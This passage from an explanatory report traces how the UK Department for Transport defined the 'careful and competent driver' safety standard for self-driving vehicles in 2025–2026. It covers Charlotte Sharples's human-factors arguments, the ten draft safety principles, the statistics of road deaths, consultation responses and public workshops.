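Sharples told the audience that "humans are fallible and humans are brilliant", and that the job of human factors is to limit the effects of human fallibility and make the most of human brilliance. She compared two air accidents. In the Kegworth disaster, the pilots shut down the working engine instead of the failed one, and 47 people died. In the "Miracle on the Hudson", the pilots landed an Airbus on a river after a bird strike and saved all 155 people on board. She said both crews were experienced and did what they believed was safest. Later analysis of Kegworth found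 many reasons for the pilots' mistake, including the cockpit's design, the number of alarms and interruptions, and the pilots' understanding of how the aircraft worked.

Flaig does not report that Sharples applied this to road statistics, but it supports what PACTS had told the MPs. A record of "human error" is little evidence of why the person erred, or of whether a machine in the same position would have done better.

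Her main argument was about responsibility. Engineers could once assign each part of a task to either the person or the machine, but she said this division was no longer clear or simple now that automation also does some of the thinking. She saw the greatest difficulty where people work in partnership with a machine but remain accountable for the result, "as we currently see with driving technologies". She repeated two points from 2016, that people lose skills when a machine takes over and that they have to supervise technology that outperforms them. This time she stressed that they are also expected to take responsibility for what it produces.

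The Act removes much of this unfairness for authorised vehicles, because the user-in-charge is not responsible for how the car drives itself. But no authorised vehicles were on British roads in December 2024. Drivers were using assistance systems, for which they remain fully responsible, and Sharples's criticism applies fully to those systems. It also applies to handovers, when a person becomes responsible for a situation the car has got them into.

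Sharples asked how to assure the safety of each part of a system and then of the whole. The "careful and competent" standard covers only part of that question. A car could drive as well as any careful person and still be part of an unsafe system if people take over from it badly. In Flaig's account, she did not comment on the standard or suggest another.

Sharples said that placing human factors experts in companies had made an enormous difference in some cases, but that there were too few of them. She therefore wanted methods that other engineers could use, and guidance for the people who assess new technologies on when to call in a specialist. Carolyn Griffiths, the former head of the Rail Accident Investigation Branch, had organised the lecture. In a follow-up for IMechE, which hosted it, she went further and called for a systematic framework of protocols and principles.

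Sharples also wanted human factors experts on national and international standards committees. DfT expects to assess most self-driving systems against national or international technical standards, and the United Nations had already agreed rules for automated lane keeping in 2020. A human factors specialist who sees a standard only after a committee of vehicle engineers has finished it is too late to influence decisions such as how a car should warn its driver.

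Finally, she called for "intelligent in-use monitoring", which means collecting and checking safety data once vehicles are on the road, and for a culture in which organisations learn from the data and share it. She noted that AI is only as good as the data used to test it, and that developers fail to predict some unusual situations. The Nottingham experiments suggest another reason for monitoring, since drivers' behaviour changed between the Monday and the Friday, and a test before the car goes on sale could easily miss that. DfT had already planned for monitoring in CAM 2025, following the Law Commissions' recommendations. Getting competing companies to share what they learn is harder, and Flaig does not report how Sharples would do it.

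Margaret Winchcomb of PACTS told the same audience that Sharples had cautioned that automation should develop slowly and bring people along at every stage. This was Winchcomb's summary, and Flaig does not quote Sharples calling for slower development. Sharples described working with automated systems as "highly beneficial" in countless cases, including autonomous freight trucks.

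## 2025 and 2026: defining the standard and asking the public

By the summer of 2025 the law had a safety benchmark that nobody had defined. On 10 June, four months before Sharples left, DfT published its *Statement of Safety Principles call for evidence*, and took responses until 1 September. Lilian Greenwood, the minister for the future of roads, wrote the foreword. Sharples's name does not appear in the document.

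DfT drew on driving law, the Highway Code and the standards behind the driving test to outline careful and competent driving, but did not define it. A careful driver is sober and attentive, follows the rules and drives cautiously to suit the conditions. Competence depends on training and experience. It includes predicting what other people will do, coping with unfamiliar situations and controlling the car in bad weather or when a component fails. Drivers also need the judgement to break a rule occasionally, for example to let an ambulance pass.

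A self-driving car meets much of the "careful" half of the standard automatically, because it does not drink or look at a phone. Some respondents pointed out, though, that a computer can also have lapses of attention when it runs short of processing power. Competence is harder to establish, since the developer has to show that the car can cope with situations its engineers did not foresee.

DfT suggested that a manufacturer could model how a careful and competent person would handle particular scenarios and check the car against the model. The manufacturer could also compare the car's overall record with figures for human drivers. The value of scenario tests depends on which scenarios are chosen, and an overall record takes a great deal of driving to build up.

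### The science plan

Sharples signed the introduction to the Department for Transport's *DfT Science, Innovation and Technology Plan 2025*, published in September 2025. She listed DfT's achievements since its previous plan in 2021, including work on cleaner shipping, zero-emission lorries and quantum technology, but did not mention self-driving vehicles.

The rest of the plan mentions self-driving vehicles only in passing. DfT notes that automation is changing drivers' responsibilities, and names automated vehicles and drones as areas where regulations and standards can encourage innovation. None of this concerns how safe the cars should be. The omission is weak evidence about Sharples's priorities because the plan is about how DfT organises science across every kind of transport.

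Some of its promises could affect future advice on self-driving. DfT promised to publish the expert advice it receives "where appropriate" and to create more short-term subgroups of the Science Advisory Council for immediate policy problems. The chief scientific adviser must ensure that DfT keeps these promises, a responsibility that has now passed to Thornley.

### What the draft principles require

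DfT published its draft principles on 17 June 2026, about eight months after Sharples left. The consultation paper, the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), contains ten of them. Self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
2. maintain control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
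6. improve road safety in Great Britain for all
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. have a design that takes account of the territory where they will operate

The Act allowed ministers to set a higher safety standard than that of careful and competent drivers, but they chose "equivalent" as the minimum. DfT argued that nobody had defined or could measure a higher standard, and that setting one would add to the requirements in a planned United Nations regulation, which also refers to a competent and careful driver. DfT expected the extra work to delay the cars and their safety benefits.

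The argument about measurement is weaker than it looks. DfT admitted that its call for evidence had not produced a clear definition of "careful and competent" either, so it described that standard as a set of behaviours. It could have described a higher standard the same way. The concern about diverging from international rules is stronger, because a manufacturer that had to prove its car safe twice might well launch it elsewhere first.

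Most of the principles come from behaviours that respondents and members of the public associated with good driving. Examiners can test these behaviours. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs the driving test, has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency to adapt its examiners' framework for automated vehicles. Officials will first use the framework to assess applications for commercial pilots, and they expect it to help with full authorisation later. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific benchmark, a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

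The tenth principle comes closest to a definition. Under it, when a company compares its car with human drivers, the data should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. This partly addresses the Science Advisory Council's concern in 2020 about software trained on American roads.

According to its title, the sixth principle is that cars should "improve road safety in Great Britain for all", but the explanation sets a weaker standard. A car should seek to minimise risk to its occupants and other road users, and to limit the harm when something goes wrong. For any particular group, however, the explanation rules out only a "disproportionate increase in risk". A company could argue that a small extra risk to motorcyclists was proportionate if everyone else became much safer. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had warned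 about this kind of trade-off in 2022.

The principles do not cover the handover to a user-in-charge, the problem Sharples raised with the Lords in 2016. DfT says the principles are for judging whether a car can drive itself, and it intends to deal with handovers elsewhere in the rules. This follows the structure of the Act, but a car could satisfy all ten principles and still return control to somebody who is not ready.

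### Why road deaths cannot settle the matter

Some people wanted a numerical standard instead, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. DfT decided against this, mainly because early deployments will be too small to produce statistically significant results. Crash rates also vary between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Casualty figures are available only after a car has been allowed onto the road.

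The arithmetic supports DfT on the first point. A witness at the 2016 Lords hearing put the death rate on motorways at one per 600 million miles. If a self-driving car had exactly that rate and deaths occurred independently, its chance of covering *n* miles without a death would be e^(−*n*/600 million). That chance is still 37% at 600 million miles, so a clean record over that distance would prove little. It falls to 5% at about 1.8 billion miles, so a regulator would need about that many death-free miles to be 95% confident that the car was no worse than the human rate.

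Deaths are more frequent on ordinary roads, which shortens the test. In *Automated vehicles* (2025), its response to the call for evidence, the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA) cited DfT's count of 1,624 deaths in 2023. If traffic that year was about 330 billion vehicle miles, there was one death for every 203 million miles.

| Human death rate to match | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
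|---|---|---|
| One per 600 million miles (motorways, as quoted in 2016) | 1.8 billion | 2.8 billion |
| One per 203 million miles (all roads, 2023) | 610 million | 960 million |

A trial fleet of 100 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would take more than 120 years to drive 610 million miles. Even then, the trial would only show that the cars matched the average driver. If careful and competent drivers caused half as many deaths per mile, the distance needed would double. The developer would also keep changing the software, so the early miles would become weaker and weaker evidence about the car on sale.

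A large difference in injuries would show up long before a difference in deaths, because injuries are much more common. RoSPA's figure of 135,480 casualties in 2023 works out at one for every 2.4 million miles. DfT points to research by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, covering 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. Average British driving would produce about 23 casualties over that distance, with a roughly three in four chance of no deaths.

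Waymo found that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The Department for Transport treats this as evidence that current vehicles can be safer than the average driver, but notes that it comes from one operator outside Britain. The findings are strong evidence that self-driving cars need not be more dangerous than people, but they do not directly show that another company's car would match a careful British driver on a single-track road in Norfolk.

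### Before and after authorisation

Deaths cannot be used to judge a car's safety before it is authorised, so the manufacturer will have to present a *safety case*, a documented argument that the car is safe, supported by simulations, track tests and driving on real roads. The Secretary of State will use the principles as a guide when assessing that evidence.

DfT reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will become safer. This is plausible but unproven. An examiner who watches a person drive for 40 minutes can assume a good deal about how that person will cope elsewhere, because people learn to drive in broadly similar ways. Software may pass the same test and then fail in a situation that people find easy. Some respondents to the call for evidence also warned that automated vehicles might be consistently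 wrong in certain scenarios, and a fault in shared software could affect thousands of cars at once.

In-use monitoring therefore has to check whether DfT's reasoning holds. The Secretary of State must publish a yearly assessment of the whole fleet's performance, including whether it is consistent with the principles. The regulator may also use the principles when deciding whether to investigate an incident or penalise a company. One car stopping in a yellow box junction may mean little, but the same mistake across a fleet would suggest a software fault.

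DfT distinguishes between "lagging" measures, such as deaths and collisions, and "leading" ones, such as near misses and minor traffic offences, which may reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. RoSPA wants companies to be required to report near misses. Several industry respondents thought leading measures were neither useful nor practical for judging a self-driving system, and another noted that equivalent data for human drivers does not usually exist.

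That last objection is sound for comparisons of self-driving cars with human drivers, but it matters much less for detecting whether a fleet has got worse since its last software update, because the regulator can compare the fleet with its own earlier record. Such monitoring would be close to what Sharples called for in her 2024 Hawksley lecture, but DfT has not yet chosen its measures.

### What organisations told DfT

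DfT received 80 responses to the 2025 call for evidence, 65 of them from organisations. These included 11 safety and road user groups, nine insurers and seven developers or manufacturers. No respondent was classed as a disability group or an academic body. This was a serious gap because one of the topics was whether the cars would recognise wheelchair users.

The Department for Transport's summary of responses, *Automated vehicles* (2026), reports that a number of respondents thought the careful and competent standard was too low. Some said it implied accepting the current number of deaths. Others argued that the public would hold machines to a higher standard than people and might reject cars that were not significantly safer. Respondents who supported the standard thought it was realistic and feared that a higher one would raise costs, slow deployment and drive investment abroad.

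RoSPA wanted careful human driving to be "a floor, not a ceiling", because self-driving cars have better sensors and do not get distracted. It also warned that drivers who rarely have to intervene lose vigilance and skill, as Sharples had told the Lords nine years earlier. DfT did make its draft standard a minimum, but included nothing that would require a company to exceed it.

Disagreement continued after the draft. In August, the Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation (CIHT), the professional body for transport planners and highway engineers, argued that self-driving vehicles should do more than match careful drivers and should measurably reduce deaths and serious injuries (CIHT, 2026). It also wanted DfT to consider whether the cars would increase traffic and draw people away from buses, walking and cycling. Even cars that drive perfectly could make a town less safe if they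 added many more vehicles to its streets.

ITS UK, the trade body for transport technology, was more favourable. Its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), published in September, called the draft a strong and sensible foundation but asked for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence. This complaint resembles the one MPs and engineers made in 2023. The ten principles describe good driving, but a developer still cannot tell from them how smoothly a car must brake or how early it must spot a cyclist.

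### What the public took the words to mean

DfT also commissioned a study of how members of the public understood the standard. The consultancies DG Cities and Reed Mobility ran it with DJS Research. The study's authors included Ed Houghton, whose earlier work the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had used, and Nick Reed, who had given evidence to the Transport Committee.

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and around Acle in rural Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately in each place. They watched a video about self-driving vehicles, questioned an expert, discussed road incidents and sorted different kinds of safety evidence. They answered surveys before and after the workshops.

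The share who thought "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for self-driving vehicles rose from 38% beforehand to 73% afterwards, while the share who were unsure fell from 45% to 17%. The share who agreed that the standard could apply to both people and machines rose from 55% to 89%.

Much of the change seems to have come from the facilitators explaining the benchmark with a graph, which ran from dangerous driving, through the average driver, to careful and competent driving as the "golden standard". The researchers found that people accepted the benchmark only when they understood that it was higher than average. Several had assumed that it meant ordinary driving. In Stirling, some non-drivers thought it should mean the top 5% of drivers, while one put half of all drivers in that category.

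This makes the 73% hard to use as support for the draft principles. The researchers described the benchmark as equivalent to the very best drivers, whereas DfT claims in the consultation paper only that drivers who meet it are better than average. A sober, attentive driver who follows the rules might be much safer than average without being among the best on the road. Participants may therefore have endorsed a stricter standard than the one ministers have proposed.

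Participants' own experience also affected their answers. Most participants who drove thought most British drivers were already careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. Rural participants wanted cars that could cope with farm machinery, horses and narrow lanes, while people in towns thought more about pedestrians. Some participants wanted the cars to have "common sense" or "intuition", which are difficult to write into a technical requirement.

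When the researchers described a road incident, participants rarely accepted any excuse and tended to say that a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. One non-driver in Leicester argued for giving machines the same leniency as people, but the general reaction suggests trouble for ministers after a real crash. Even if a company showed that its car had met the legal standard, the public might take the crash itself as proof that the car had not.

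Participants also cared about who did the checking, and did not want manufacturers to assess themselves. When asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world safety results and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent human driver. The sample was small, not nationally representative and made up of people willing to spend time discussing the subject, so the figures help show how people reason but do not measure national opinion.

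### Do people want "considerably safer" cars?

The workshops partly support the Science Advisory Council's 2020 prediction that the public would expect this of driverless vehicles. Most participants expected the cars to be better than people, and some non-drivers in Norfolk wanted near perfection. But once they understood "careful and competent" as a high standard, most did not ask for a higher one.

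Another DG Cities study, *Safety first?*, is closer to the council's view. According to the Department for Transport, it found that safety was not a priority for many respondents, but that raising safety above the level of careful and competent drivers could significantly increase support.

The findings conflict less than they appear to, because they use different baselines. The council compared the cars with human drivers in general, while the workshops asked about careful and competent drivers. A car that matches careful and competent drivers is considerably safer than what most people are used to only if those drivers crash far less often than average. DfT has not published an estimate of that difference, so the public cannot know how much safer the cars are supposed to be.

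The study recommended building the principles around behaviour, which DfT did. It also recommended detailed outcome measures so that industry could report its progress to government and the public. The draft contains no safety outcomes beyond the two general aims already in the Act.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the principles are still a draft. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the minister Simon Lightwood (2026) told Parliament that the government planned to lay the final statement before it in 2027. Both Houses must approve the statement before it takes effect. DfT expects the wider rules to be in place in the second half of 2027. Trials can go ahead before then, and Future Transport News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles* reports that the government had already launched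 a pilot programme when it opened the consultation.
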